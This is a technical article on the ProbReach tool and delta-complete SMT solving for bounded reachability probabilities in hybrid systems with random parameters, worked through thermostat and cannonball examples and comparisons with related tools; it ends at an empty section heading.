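# ProbReach: Guaranteed Reachability Probabilities for Hybrid Systems with Random Parameters

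## Hybrid systems and solvers that allow a small numerical error

ProbReach is a software tool that calculates how likely a machine is to end up in a particular state, usually a dangerous one. Fedor Shmarov and Paolo Zuliani wrote it at Newcastle University and first described it in 2014. The user supplies a mathematical model of the machine, in the form of a hybrid system with some random quantities. The tool returns an interval, such as 0.47 to 0.48, that is certain to contain the model's probability of reaching that state. Ordinary simulation cannot guarantee this, because it tries only a sample of cases and rounds its arithmetic. ProbReach can guarantee it because it uses a type of logic solver in which numerical error can make only one of the two possible answers wrong.

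### A thermostat as a hybrid system

A hybrid system is a model that follows one set of differential equations for a while and then switches abruptly to another. Engineers use such models for physical equipment under digital control, such as insulin pumps and aircraft autopilots. *ProbReach* (Shmarov and Zuliani, 2014) illustrates its input format with a thermostat that has two modes. In the cooling mode, the heater is off and the temperature x follows dx/dt = −x, so it decays towards 0. In the heating mode, x follows dx/dt = −(x − 30), so it climbs towards 30. These equations are called flows. A jump takes the system from cooling to heating when x falls to 18, and another takes it back when x rises to 22.

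A jump can also include a reset, which gives the variables new values. The thermostat's resets change nothing, since turning on the heater does not instantly warm the room. The running example in *Probabilistic Bounded Reachability for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Shmarov, 2018) is a bouncing cannonball, where the reset multiplies the ball's speed by a coefficient between 0.5 and 0.9 at each bounce. A mode can also have an invariant, a condition that must hold for as long as the system stays in that mode. According to *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014), jump conditions specify when a system may leave a mode, and invariants specify when it must. The thermostat's cooling mode has the invariant x ≥ 18 and the jump condition x ≤ 18, so the heater can come on only when x = 18.

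This model can be solved by hand. If the room starts cooling from 30, its temperature is 30e^(−t), which reaches 18 at t ≈ 0.51. The heater then comes on, and the temperature becomes 30 − 12e^(−s), where s is the time since the heater came on. At t = 0.6 the temperature is about 19.0. If the room starts at 27.3 instead, the heater comes on sooner, at t ≈ 0.42, and the temperature has reached 20.0 by t = 0.6.

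### Reachability as a formula

Reachability is the question of whether a system can get to a goal state, which in safety work is normally the state to avoid. Bounded reachability limits the question to a fixed number of jumps, called the reachability depth l, and sets a fixed limit on the time spent in each mode. In the thermostat model, the goal is to be heating at time 0.6 with a temperature between 19.9 and 20.1, and the limit is 5 time units per mode. Only l = 1 needs checking, because the system is cooling after zero or two jumps, and three jumps take at least 0.606 time units.

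For l = 1 the whole question becomes one formula about real numbers. There exist a start temperature a between, say, 25 and 35, and durations t₀ and t₁ between 0 and 5, such that

- a·e^(−t₀) = 18 (the room cools until the jump),
- t₀ + t₁ = 0.6 (the clock reads 0.6 at the end),
- 19.9 ≤ 30 − 12e^(−t₁) ≤ 20.1 (the goal holds then),
- a·e^(−t) ≥ 18 for every t from 0 to t₀, and 30 − 12e^(−t) ≤ 22 for every t from 0 to t₁ (the invariants).

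The formula is true because a = 27.3, t₀ = 0.417 and t₁ = 0.183 satisfy it. Larger systems give longer formulas with the same structure. Shmarov lists every sequence of modes of the required length that leads from a starting mode to a goal mode, writes one chain of flows, jumps and resets for each, and joins the chains with "or". Most differential equations have no closed-form solution like 30e^(−t). The formula then contains the solution as a function, and the solver only needs a way to approximate that function to any desired accuracy.

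### Why exact answers are unavailable

A question is undecidable when no algorithm always stops with the correct yes or no answer. Reachability without bounds is undecidable even for linear hybrid systems, whose flows and conditions use only addition and rational constants. Limiting the number of jumps and the time rules out endless runs and leaves a finite formula, but the arithmetic in that formula is still difficult.

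Alfred Tarski proved, in work published in 1948, that an algorithm can decide any formula about real numbers built from addition and multiplication, though its running time grows very quickly with the formula's length. No algorithm can do this for all formulas that also include the sine function. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, such formulas can express the statement that a polynomial equation has an integer solution. Deciding whether such a solution exists is Hilbert's tenth problem, which Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich proved undecidable.

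The proof that formulas with sine are undecidable needs variables that range over all the integers, but in bounded reachability every variable has limits. In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) left open whether these formulas remain undecidable once every variable is bounded, and thought it plausible that they do. They did show that bounded formulas are undecidable if they may use any computable function or constant, meaning one that a program can approximate to any precision. For any computer program, we can define a number as the sum of 2^(−i) over every step i by which the program has stopped. The number is zero if the program never stops and positive if it does. Running the program for long enough gives the number to any precision, but an algorithm that could always tell whether it is exactly zero would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to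 be impossible. So no algorithm can decide every formula of the form "this number equals 0", even though these formulas have no variables.

### Delta-weakening

An algorithm can avoid this difficulty by computing the same number to within δ/4, where δ is a small chosen tolerance. If the result is above δ/2, the number must be positive, and otherwise the number must be below δ. Telling "not zero" from "nearly zero" is therefore easy, provided that either answer is acceptable when both are true.

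*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) made this into a general definition. The δ-weakening of a formula relaxes every constraint by δ, so f ≥ 0 becomes f ≥ −δ, and f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ. Any values that satisfy the original formula also satisfy the weakened one, but the reverse does not always hold. A δ-complete solver takes a formula and a δ and returns either "unsat", meaning the formula is false, or "δ-sat", meaning its δ-weakening is true. If both hold, the solver may return either answer.

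The formula "some x in [0, 1] has x² ≤ −0.001" is false because squares are never negative. With δ = 0.01 it weakens to x² ≤ 0.009, which x = 0 satisfies. The solver can therefore correctly return either "unsat" or "delta-sat", and a user who gets "delta-sat" still doesn't know whether the original formula is true. With any δ below 0.001, the weakened formula is also false, so the solver must return "unsat".

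A short proof shows that such solvers exist by describing a procedure. The procedure first turns every inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable, which here gives x² + 0.001 + v = 0 with v ≥ 0. It then lays a grid over the allowed values, fine enough that the left-hand side changes by less than δ/4 between any point and its nearest grid point, and evaluates the left-hand side at each grid point with an error below δ/8. If some result is below δ/2 in absolute value, the true value there is below 5δ/8, so the weakened formula is true. Otherwise, the true value is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and therefore at least δ/8 everywhere in between, so it is never zero and the formula is false. In the example, the smallest value is 0.001, at x = 0 and v = 0. With δ = 0.01, this is below the threshold of 0.005, and the procedure returns "delta-sat". With δ = 0.001, the threshold is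 0.0005, no result is below it, and the procedure correctly finds the formula false.

Checking every point on a grid is impractical because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables, so practical solvers compute with whole intervals and discard regions that cannot contain a solution. Suppose x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. For y between 2 and 4, the left-hand side lies between −15 and −2, so the solver discards that half. It keeps discarding and halving until nothing remains ("unsat") or only a tiny box is left ("delta-sat"). Gao and colleagues proved that this method is delta-complete exactly when the discarding step meets three conditions: it never enlarges a box, never keeps a box that interval arithmetic has ruled out, and never discards a true solution. The worst-case running time is still exponential. With functions like sine and the exponential,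 the problem is NP-complete, about as hard as the Boolean problems that industrial solvers routinely handle. With differential equations it can be PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder.

### Which answer to trust

For reachability, "unsat" proves that no run of the model reaches the goal within the bounds, and numerical error can't affect this result. "Delta-sat" is weaker. It means that either the system reaches the goal, or it would if the numbers in its description changed by up to δ. For example, a thermostat that starts at 27.62 degrees is at about 19.895 degrees at time 0.6, just below the goal's lower limit. With δ = 0.01, that limit drops to 19.89, so the solver may return "delta-sat" even though the system misses the goal.

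Gao and colleagues consider such false alarms useful in safety checks, arguing that a design is hardly safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This is persuasive if δ corresponds to a disturbance that could really happen, but it may not, because the weakening applies to the formula as written rather than to the physical system. For example, δ = 0.01 weakens x² ≤ −0.001 to x² ≤ 0.009, which can be true, so there is a false alarm. Multiplying both sides of the original inequality by 1,000 doesn't change its meaning, but the same δ now gives 1000x² ≤ −0.99, which is false, and the false alarm disappears. An engineer who wants δ to represent sensor error therefore has to choose the units accordingly. Some formulas, called robust, keep their truth value under a small enough weakening, so a small enough δ eliminates false alarms for them. Reducing δ doesn't help with a false formula that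 even the smallest weakening would make true.

### dReal and dReach

dReal is an open-source solver built on these principles, and dReach is the program that applies it to hybrid systems. Given a model and a depth l, dReach writes out the bounded reachability formula and passes it to dReal. Gao and colleagues tested dReach in 2014 on models of heart rhythm, prostate cancer treatment and a quadcopter, among others. A heart model with eight modes, unrolled to 23 jumps and 293 variables, took 135 seconds on a desktop processor. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The cancer model, with only two jumps and 41 variables, took almost six minutes. On one system of just three equations dReach did not finish in reasonable time, while a rival tool, Flow*, handled it efficiently. The culprit was the library that encloses solutions of differential equations in boxes, whose boxes blew up on that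 system.

Invariants also complicate the problem, because they must hold at every moment, which adds a "for all" condition to a formula that otherwise contains only "there exists". The theory covered such formulas from the start, but practical methods took longer to develop. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) handles them by combining interval methods with a search for counterexamples, and applies this approach to optimisation and controller design.

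### The question ProbReach adds

dReach gives a yes or a no, and for many machines neither is much use. In the model file of Shmarov and Zuliani the thermostat's start temperature is random, with a normal distribution of mean 30 and standard deviation 1. Some starts lead to the goal and others do not, so dReach can only report that the goal is possible. ProbReach is for the next question: how probable is it? False alarms matter more here than in a safety check. If the tool counted every "delta-sat" as a hit, the total could only come out too high, which would do for an upper limit on the probability but not for a lower one. ProbReach therefore has to get both limits out of "unsat" answers alone.

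Shmarov and Zuliani released their first ProbReach paper in October 2014 and published it at the hybrid systems conference HSCC in 2015. *ProbReach* (Shmarov and Zuliani, 2015), a follow-up with the same short title, extended the tool to discrete random parameters and to nondeterministic ones, which have a range but no distribution. Two papers followed in 2016, one of which added estimates from random samples. In 2017, Shmarov, Zuliani and four colleagues used the tool to design controllers for an artificial pancreas. Shmarov's thesis of January 2018 is the fullest account of the method. The code is open source on GitHub, but it is uncertain whether anyone still maintains it. The best evidence of maintenance comes from cogpy's *probreacog*, a copy of the code that someone else has extended. Its build instructions call for a 2024 version of a testing library, but whoever copied the code may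 have made that edit. The underlying solver seems to change little now, as the installation notes for dReal 4 stop at Ubuntu 22.04 and macOS 13, both from 2022. Zuliani has since moved to Sapienza University of Rome, where his courses include one on formal methods for engineering AI-based systems.

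## What the reachability probability is, and which kinds of randomness it covers

The probability for the thermostat can be calculated by hand. A room that starts at *a* degrees takes ln(*a*/18) time units to cool to 18. That leaves 0.6 − ln(*a*/18) for heating, so the temperature at time 0.6 is 30 − 12·e^(−0.6)·*a*/18, or about 30 − 0.366*a*. This is between 19.9 and 20.1 when *a* is between 27.06 and 27.61. Since *a* is normally distributed with mean 30 and standard deviation 1, the thermostat reaches its goal with a probability of about 0.0067.

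The general definition has the same two steps. The first is to collect the parameter values that lead to the goal, and the second is to measure their total probability.

### Goal set and probability function

Shmarov starts from a parametric hybrid system, whose flows, jumps and other parts may depend on parameters. Each parameter takes a value from an interval or a finite list of numbers before the system starts, and keeps that value to the end (dp/dt = 0 in Shmarov and Zuliani's slides). The model must meet two mild mathematical conditions. Its functions must be computable, and its differential equations must be Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the rates of change at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Each starting state then has exactly one trajectory within a mode.

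A stochastic parametric hybrid system is such a system H together with a probability measure μ over some of its parameters. The parameters that μ covers are random, and the others are nondeterministic. Write r for the values of the random parameters and p for the values of the nondeterministic ones. For a reachability depth l, the goal set is

G = {(r, p) : H with parameters (r, p) can reach the goal in l jumps}.

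For a particular p, the slice G(p) contains every r for which (r, p) belongs to G. The reachability probability is the measure of that slice:

Pr(p) = ∫ dμ(r), taken over r in G(p).

For continuous random parameters, the probability is the integral of their probability density over the slice. For discrete ones, it is the sum of the probabilities of the values in the slice. The result is a function of p. Nondeterministic parameters have no distribution to average over, so a model that has them gets a range of probabilities, while a model without them gets a single number.

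Shmarov also assumes that the random parameters are independent. A modeller can often still include correlated quantities by writing one as a function of the other plus an independent error, and the model's starting values may depend on its parameters through any computable function.

### The cannonball

Shmarov's running example has a closed-form answer, which makes it a good check on everything that follows. A ball leaves the ground at speed v and angle α, with no air resistance. Its height after t seconds is v·sin α·t − 4.9t², so it lands at t = 2v·sin α/9.8, having travelled v²·sin(2α)/9.8 metres. It then bounces at the same angle with its speed multiplied by K, which multiplies the length of the second flight by K². The distance at the second landing is therefore

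v²·sin(2α)·(1 + K²)/9.8.

The random speed v is normally distributed with mean 25 and standard deviation 3. The random angle is 45 degrees with probability 0.9, 60 degrees with probability 0.09 and 30 degrees with probability 0.01. The bounce factor K is nondeterministic and lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The goal is to land at 100 metres or more after one bounce, so l = 1.

For a given angle and bounce factor, the ball reaches the goal when its speed is at least

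v* = √(980 / (sin(2α)·(1 + K²))).

Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. Then

Pr(K) = Σ qᵢ·[1 − Φ((v*ᵢ − 25)/3)],

where i runs over the three angles and qᵢ is the probability of each. Take K = 0.7. At 45 degrees sin(2α) is 1, so the ball needs a speed of 25.646, which it reaches or exceeds with probability 0.4147. The other two angles both have sin(2α) = 0.866. They need 27.558, and the probability of that is 0.1969. The total is 0.9 × 0.4147 + 0.1 × 0.1969, which comes to 0.39296 before rounding.

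The same formula gives 0.147 at K = 0.5 and 0.696 at K = 0.9. Not knowing the bounce factor therefore matters a great deal here, and anyone who wants a single figure has to supply a distribution for K and defend it. (The closed form ignores the model's limit of 10 seconds per flight. That limit excludes only launches above 56 metres per second, more than ten standard deviations from the mean.)

The depth l means exactly l jumps, not at most l. To cover "at most l", *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (Shmarov and Zuliani, 2014) joins the formulas for the different depths with "or". Adding the probabilities for each depth would overcount, because one parameter value can reach the goal at several depths. At K = 0.7, the ball is beyond 100 metres at its first landing with probability 0.016 and at its second with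 probability 0.393. Every shot that succeeds at the first landing also succeeds at the second, so the probability of success within one bounce is 0.393, not the sum, 0.409.

### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the speed is fixed at 25. At 45 degrees the ball reaches 100 metres when 1 + K² is at least 1.568, that is, when K is at least about 0.7537. The other angles never succeed, though at K = 0.9 they reach 99.97 metres. So Pr(K) jumps from 0 to 0.9 at K ≈ 0.7537. Any range of K with values on both sides of the jump, however narrow, needs a probability interval at least 0.9 long. The random speed in the original model removes the jump, because a small change in K changes the required speed only slightly, and a normal distribution puts little probability on a small range of speeds.

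A goal can be reachable even when the probability of reaching it is zero. If the goal were to land at exactly 100 metres, one speed would achieve it for each angle and each K, so dReach would rightly report that the goal is possible. But a single speed has probability zero under a normal distribution, so Pr(K) would be 0 for every K. An "unsat" answer from the solver is therefore a stronger safety result than a reachability probability of 0, because it rules out reaching the goal on every run, not just on almost every run.

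When a model leaves the choice between jumps open, a parameter value belongs to the goal set if at least one run with that value reaches the goal. Suppose a random parameter is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The system can jump to mode 0 or mode 1, and the goal is to be in the mode that matches the parameter. Some run succeeds for either value, so the reachability probability is 1, but a controller that has to choose without seeing the parameter can succeed with probability at most 0.6. Choices that may depend on random outcomes in this way are called prophetic. They can only make the reachability probability too high, so it is still a valid upper limit on the probability of an accident, but it can be badly wrong as a forecast of what the system will actually do. Nondeterministic parameters don't have this problem, because the definition fixes p before measuring the random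 values. Shmarov and Zuliani's 2014 paper avoids it for jumps as well, by considering only systems in which at most one jump is possible at any time.

The integral over the slice G(p) also makes sense only if the slice is measurable, and some sets of real numbers are not. The 2014 paper assumes that the sets in the model's description are Borel, meaning they can be built from intervals by countable unions, intersections and complements, and treats the slice's measurability as an immediate consequence. This overlooks the "there exists" in the reachability formula, which can turn a Borel set into one that is not Borel. Shmarov's thesis attempts a full proof, but the last step fails. That step needs the set of values y for which a condition fails at every x, but the thesis constructs the set of y for which it fails at some x.

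The probability exists whether or not the model has invariants. Without invariants, the model's conditions compare continuous functions with zero over bounded ranges, so the parameter values and jump times that satisfy them form a countable union of closed, bounded sets. Dropping the jump times leaves another union of the same type, which is Borel. This argument can fail when there are invariants, but the slice is still the projection of a Borel set, and a theorem of Nikolai Lusin shows that every such projection is measurable.

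### Randomness that arrives during the run

All the randomness in this definition is present at the start. This suits quantities like a patient's weight or a manufacturing tolerance, but not gusts of wind or sensor noise, which introduce new random values while the system is running.

Treating a random quantity as fixed rather than redrawn at each step can greatly raise or lower the computed probability. For example, a controller might add up 100 readings from a sensor whose error at each reading is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error is a fixed property of the sensor, the total error is 100 times a single draw, and it exceeds 30 with probability 0.38. If each reading has an independent error, the total has a standard deviation of only 10, and the probability falls to 0.0013. But the probability that at least one reading is more than 3 too high is 0.0013 with the fixed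 error and 0.13 with independent errors. A modeller who picks the wrong kind of randomness can therefore get an interval that is computed correctly for the model but is wrong for the real system by a factor of a hundred or more.

Models of the second kind come in several forms. A jump can be random, as when a ball bounces nine times out of ten and otherwise sticks in the mud. *SReach* (2014) defines such systems separately from those with random parameters. In discrete-time models, noise enters at every step. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a heated room whose next temperature is a function of the current one plus a new random term. It also gives a continuous-time version of the room, a stochastic differential equation in which Brownian motion perturbs the temperature continuously and small shocks arrive at random times. A model can also contain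 random clocks, which are timers that run out after a random delay, such as the time until a pump fails.

ProbReach handles none of these directly. In their first tool paper, Shmarov and Zuliani planned to add jumps whose probabilities depend on the state, and in the other 2014 paper they listed stochastic differential equations as future work. The model class in the 2018 thesis still allows randomness only in the parameters. A user can encode a limited number of fresh draws by adding a parameter for each one, but the computation required grows quickly.

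### What other tools cover

| Tool or method | Randomness | Main restriction | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbReach | parameters set at the start, discrete or continuous | limited jumps and time | interval certain to contain the probability |
| SiSAT | discrete choices, including at jumps | no continuous distributions in its formal mode | numerically guaranteed answer |
| CSiSAT | continuous, within a bounded range | no differential equations | probability that a formula holds |
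| Probability boxes | uncertain parameters within a finite range | no jumps | limits on a distribution function |
| ProHVer | continuous or discrete draws | intervals chosen by hand | upper limit on the highest probability |
| FAUST2 | fresh noise at each step | discrete time | probability from a finite approximation |
| IMPaCT | fresh noise at each step | discrete time | lower and upper limits |
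| PRoTECT | noise at each step or in continuous time | polynomial dynamics | lower limit on the probability of staying safe |
| RealySt | random clocks | simple flows, limited time | probability with an integration error |

SiSAT is the tool most closely related to ProbReach. It adds a random quantifier to the solver's logic, alongside "there exists" and "for all". "There exists" takes the best value over its variable, while the random quantifier takes the average, weighted by probability. The order of the quantifiers determines whether a choice comes before or after a draw. In the example with two modes, choosing first gives 0.6 and drawing first gives 1. CSiSAT extends the logic to continuous variables. Shmarov grants that CSiSAT solves a more general problem than reachability, but objects that the paper behind it does not discuss how accurate the results are.

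A probability box is a pair of curves with the true distribution function between them. Validated integration, which encloses the solution of a differential equation in boxes that account for all rounding errors, can produce such curves for a quantity like blood glucose at a given time. The values of the two curves at a threshold then bound the probability that the quantity is below that threshold. Shmarov objects that the gap between the curves may be wide, with no stated way to make it arbitrarily small.

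ProHVer uses interval abstraction, which D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026) explain in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*. It replaces a continuous draw with a random choice among a few intervals, followed by a nondeterministic choice of a value inside the chosen one. For the cannonball at K = 0.7, cutting the speeds at 25 gives two halves with probability 0.5 each. No launch in the lower half reaches 100 metres and only some in the upper half do, so the probability of reaching 100 metres is between 0 and 0.5. Finer intervals bring these limits closer together. ProHVer users have to pick the intervals themselves, and according to D'Argenio and colleagues, the reachability analysis of the hybrid system is the step that slows ProHVer down.

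For fresh noise at each step, the usual approach is to cut the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state of a finite Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities. FAUST2 works this way. IMPaCT, a newer tool, computes lower and upper bounds for each transition probability, so the final result also has guaranteed bounds. The drawback is that each further variable multiplies the number of cells. For a three-variable model of automated anaesthesia, Abate and colleagues report 2,541 states, and the slowest part of the computation took a minute.

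PRoTECT searches for a barrier certificate and needs no grid. The certificate is a polynomial that is at most γ on the starting states, at least λ on the unsafe states, and expected to rise by at most c per step. The probability of becoming unsafe within T steps is then at most (γ + cT)/λ. For a noisy version of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, the tool found γ = 0.006, λ = 0.04 and c = 0.0004 in 15 seconds. Over five steps this gives a bound of 0.2, so the system stays safe with probability at least 0.8. The report calls this 0.8 a "confidence", although no sampling is involved. The certificate gives only an upper bound, so the true probability of failure could be far below 0.2. PRoTECT can also compute such bounds for stochastic differential equations.

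Very rare events under continuous noise can still only be estimated. In the same report, a model of two self-driving cars changing lanes has collision probabilities as low as 5 in 10 million. Plain simulation returned zero for the three settings where collisions were rarest. A method that repeatedly copies the simulated runs closest to a collision produced nonzero estimates, but without guaranteed limits.

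### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Random clocks have been studied the most steadily. The tools for them compute flowpipes, which are sequences of sets that together contain every state the system can reach. These tools handle rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change stays between two constants, and simpler related models. Da Silva, Schupp and Remke (2023) gave algorithms for the highest and lowest reachability probabilities in *Optimizing Reachability Probabilities for a Restricted Class of Stochastic Hybrid Automata*. Delicaris, Schupp and colleagues (2023) addressed the highest probability in rectangular automata, where the question of prophetic choices arises again, in *Maximizing Reachability Probabilities in Rectangular Automata with Random Clocks*. Stübbe, Remke and Ábrahám (2025) focused on speed in *Scaling Up Reachability Analysis for Rectangular Automata with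 Random Clocks*. Delicaris, Ábrahám and Remke (April 2026) addressed the lowest probability in *Minimum Reachability Probabilities in Rectangular Automata with Random Clocks*.

The tool from this line of work is RealySt. Delicaris, Stübbe and colleagues, in *RealySt*, state that it computes the reachable sets exactly and that all the error comes from the final integration over the random variables. ProbReach does nearly the reverse, approximating reachability so that it can handle nonlinear flows. RealySt's exactness requires simple dynamics. Scale is also a problem because, as D'Argenio and colleagues point out, every timer reset adds a random variable and therefore a dimension to the state space. Their method, published in July 2026, avoids this for systems that consist only of timers and modes, and gives upper bounds on the highest probability and lower bounds on the lowest.

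ProbReach has changed little by comparison. Abate and colleagues list it among nine tools for assessing reachability probabilities, but its only benchmark result in their table dates from 2020. The three tools new to the 2025 competition were IMPaCT, PRoTECT and IntervalMDP.jl, which also works with limits on transition probabilities. None is designed for continuous-time hybrid systems with random parameters. The competition had no stochastic category in 2024. The 2026 proceedings, EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), contain no report on stochastic models, although PRoTECT appears there in the category for nonlinear systems.

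## Deciding whether a whole box of parameter values reaches the goal

The goal set of the cannonball came from a formula for its landing distance. Most models have no such formula, and testing parameter values one at a time would never finish, because even a short interval contains infinitely many. ProbReach therefore works with parameter boxes, which are products of intervals, one for each parameter. For example, a box can combine bounce factors from 0.8 to 0.9 with a speed of exactly 25, because an interval can have zero length. For each box, ProbReach tries to prove either that every value in it reaches the goal or that none does.

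### Two queries, three verdicts

Shmarov builds the procedure from two queries to a delta-complete solver. For a box B and a reachability depth l, they are:

1. Does some value in B reach the goal in l jumps? If the solver returns "unsat", no value does. The box is outside the goal set and the procedure stops.
2. Does some value in B fail to reach the goal in l jumps? If the solver returns "unsat", no value fails, and the box is inside the goal set.

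If the solver returns "delta-sat" both times, the box is undecided.

Both verdicts are sound because they rely only on "unsat" answers, and numerical error can make only "delta-sat" answers wrong. An "unsat" answer to the first query proves that no value in the box reaches the goal, but the first query can't prove that every value does. The second query can, because it asks whether any value in the box fails to reach the goal, and "unsat" means that none does. The solver can't return "unsat" to both queries, because a box contains at least one value, and that value either reaches the goal or doesn't. Numerical error can therefore leave a box undecided that exact arithmetic would have decided, but it can't produce a wrong verdict.

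Shmarov tries this on the cannonball with the speed fixed at 25, the angle at 0.7854 radians (45 degrees) and δ = 0.001. The goal is again to land at 100 metres or more after one bounce. The distances in the table come from the closed form, 63.78·(1 + K²) metres. The solver works from the differential equations, without this formula.

| Bounce factor K | Distance at second landing | Does some value reach 100 m? | Does some value fall short? | Verdict |
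|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 79.7 to 86.7 m | unsat | not needed | outside |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 104.6 to 115.4 m | delta-sat | unsat | inside |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 95.0 to 104.6 m | delta-sat | delta-sat | undecided |

The first two boxes miss or clear the mark by several metres, so relaxing the conditions by a thousandth makes no difference. The third box contains the goal set's border at K ≈ 0.7537, and both of its "delta-sat" answers are true of the original model.

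### A query that the solvers could not handle

The first query uses only "there exists". For the cannonball, it is true if some bounce factor K, first flight time t₀ and second flight time t₁ take the ball to 100 metres. The second query is harder, because a launch fails only if no pair of times works. It is true if there is a K such that, for every t₀ and every t₁ between 0 and 10 seconds, the ball either isn't landing at t₀ or doesn't land beyond 100 metres at t₁. With l jumps, the query has l + 1 of these "for every" times.

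Shmarov knew of no public solver in January 2018 that could take such a formula. dReal and a similar program, iSAT-ODE, allowed one "for every" time in a formula of this type, enough for the second query only when l = 0. He therefore replaced the query with a set of simpler formulas, one for each place where a run can get stuck:

- fail_j, for j from 0 to l − 1: the system can make its first j jumps, but then the condition for the next jump is false at every moment.
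- fail_l: the system can make all l jumps, but then the goal condition is false at every moment.

Each formula has a single "for every" time, the time spent in the mode where the run gets stuck. The new second query is whether some value in B satisfies at least one of them. (If several sequences of modes lead to the goal, the value must fail on all of them.)

"Unsat" still proves that the box is inside, because every value in it has a run that reaches the goal. For any such value, fail_0 is false, so the condition for the first jump holds at some moment, and the system can jump then. Since fail_1 is also false, the second jump is possible at some moment, no matter when the first one happened. The same argument applies to each later jump until the last mode, where the goal holds at some moment because fail_l is false.

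For the cannonball, fail_0 means the ball never lands, and fail_1 means it lands once but never lands again beyond 100 metres. With K = 0.8, the ball lands after 3.61 seconds and again 2.89 seconds later, at 104.6 metres, so both formulas are false.

The second query must include the formulas for the earlier jumps, because a query that covers only the last mode is false even for values that never reach that mode. Shmarov and Zuliani used such a query in the longer of their 2014 papers and wrongly took "unsat" to mean that every value in the box reaches the goal.

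The 2014 rule can wrongly place a box inside the goal set, as it would for a thermostat that can spend at most 0.5 time units in each mode and whose goal is to be heating at 19 degrees or more. If the room starts at 29.68 degrees or below, it cools to 18 in time, the heater comes on, and the room reaches 19 degrees within another 0.09 time units. If the room starts warmer, the heater doesn't come on within the limit. For the box of starting temperatures between 29 and 30, some values reach the goal, and every value that leads to heating also reaches 19 degrees, so the 2014 rule would put the whole box inside the goal set. With the starting temperature normally distributed around 30, this would make the lower limit on the probability about 0.13 too high. The thesis version leaves the box undecided because fail_0 is true for the warmer rooms. The 2014 rule doesn't make this error in models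 where every run makes all its jumps in time.

### Jumps with a choice of times

The new query can also be too strict. Its formulas are all false only if the system reaches the goal for every possible choice of jump times, but reachability by definition requires only one choice that leads to the goal.

Shmarov demonstrates this with a small change to the cannonball example. The original jump condition requires the height to be 0 and the time to be greater than 0. Without the second part, the ball can "bounce" at the moment of launch, when its height is also 0. It then loses speed immediately, and with K = 0.8 its only flight covers 40.8 metres. The box from 0.8 to 0.9 still belongs to the goal set, because the ball can always bounce at the proper time instead. But fail_1 is now true for every K in the box, so the tool reports the box as undecided. A smaller δ or smaller boxes would not help,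 because at this speed a ball that bounces at launch travels at most 51.7 metres, so the tool could not put any box inside the goal set.

The loss can leave more boxes undecided, but the tool's "inside" and "outside" verdicts are still correct. The loss disappears if all the jumps are deterministic, meaning that each jump condition holds at no more than one moment after the system enters the mode. There is then only one way to arrive in each mode, so "every choice" and "some choice" are the same, and Shmarov proves that the new query is equivalent to the original.

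The stricter query has an advantage when the model does not fix the jump times. An "outside" verdict then means that no choice of jump times leads to the goal, and an "inside" verdict means that every choice does, provided that the system makes its jumps. For the altered cannonball, "undecided" reasonably describes a box where the outcome depends on when the ball bounces.

Restoring the condition t > 0 makes the cannonball's jump deterministic again, but in theory δ-weakening can undo this. The δ-weakening of t > 0 is t > −δ, which allows t = 0, so the weakened fail_1 is true for every K at this speed. "Delta-sat" would then be a correct answer to the second query for the box from 0.8 to 0.9, however small δ is. "Unsat" is also correct, because the unweakened formula is false. Shmarov's results include boxes inside the goal set, so in practice the tool can obtain "unsat", the more useful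 answer.

### Invariants

The new query also leaves out invariants, because each one would add another "for every" quantifier over time. Shmarov assumes for simplicity that the model has none.

Deleting the invariants from a model can invalidate an "inside" verdict but not an "outside" one. Deleting a condition can only add runs, so if no run in the larger set reaches the goal, no real run does either. But a run that does reach the goal may be one that the invariants forbid. For example, without the thermostat's upper limit of 22 degrees, a heated room keeps warming past 25 degrees. If the goal were to be heating at 25 degrees, the procedure would put every starting temperature inside the goal set, although the real thermostat never reaches the goal.

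Shmarov's remedy is to check invariants separately, by proving that no run reaches a state that violates them. This takes up to l more reachability queries, none longer than the original. Shmarov and Zuliani (2016), in *SMT-Based Reasoning for Uncertain Hybrid Domains*, instead write the invariants into both queries. *Quantifier-free encoding of invariants for hybrid systems* rewrites invariants so that they no longer contain "for every". It solves problems for which ignoring the invariants is too coarse, but reports that solvers for nonlinear arithmetic still can't handle large problems.

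### Mapping the goal set without probabilities

The verdicts are useful even in a model with no random parameters, for example when an engineer wants to find which settings of a device lead to a desired result. This task is called parameter set synthesis. The tool starts with the whole range of settings and repeatedly halves each undecided box along every side until the undecided boxes are smaller than a chosen size. It adds a dummy random parameter, which has no effect on the model, so that it can reuse the program that computes probabilities. The program then reports the interval [1, 1] for a box inside the goal set, [0, 0] for one outside and [0, 1] for an undecided one.

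The labels [1, 1] and [0, 0] hold for every value in the box. Shmarov and Zuliani's workshop paper suggests using them for planning, where a box inside the goal set is a range of plans that are all certain to work. An engineer can also use such a box to see how much a setting can vary without changing the result.

Shmarov maps the cannonball's goal set this way for K between 0.5 and 0.9, with the speed and angle fixed as before. He sets δ to 0.000001 and the size limit to 0.00001, which takes 16 rounds of halving to reach. This produces 17 boxes. Eight are outside the goal set and together cover K from 0.5 to 0.753656006, and eight are inside it and cover K from 0.753662109 to 0.9. The one undecided box lies between them and is about 0.000006 wide.

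With one parameter, the border of this goal set is a single point, and each round of halving leaves only one box that contains it. With two parameters, the border is usually a curve, and halving the sides of the boxes roughly doubles the number along it. The computation needed for a precise map therefore grows quickly with the number of parameters.

### Mixed boxes and false alarms

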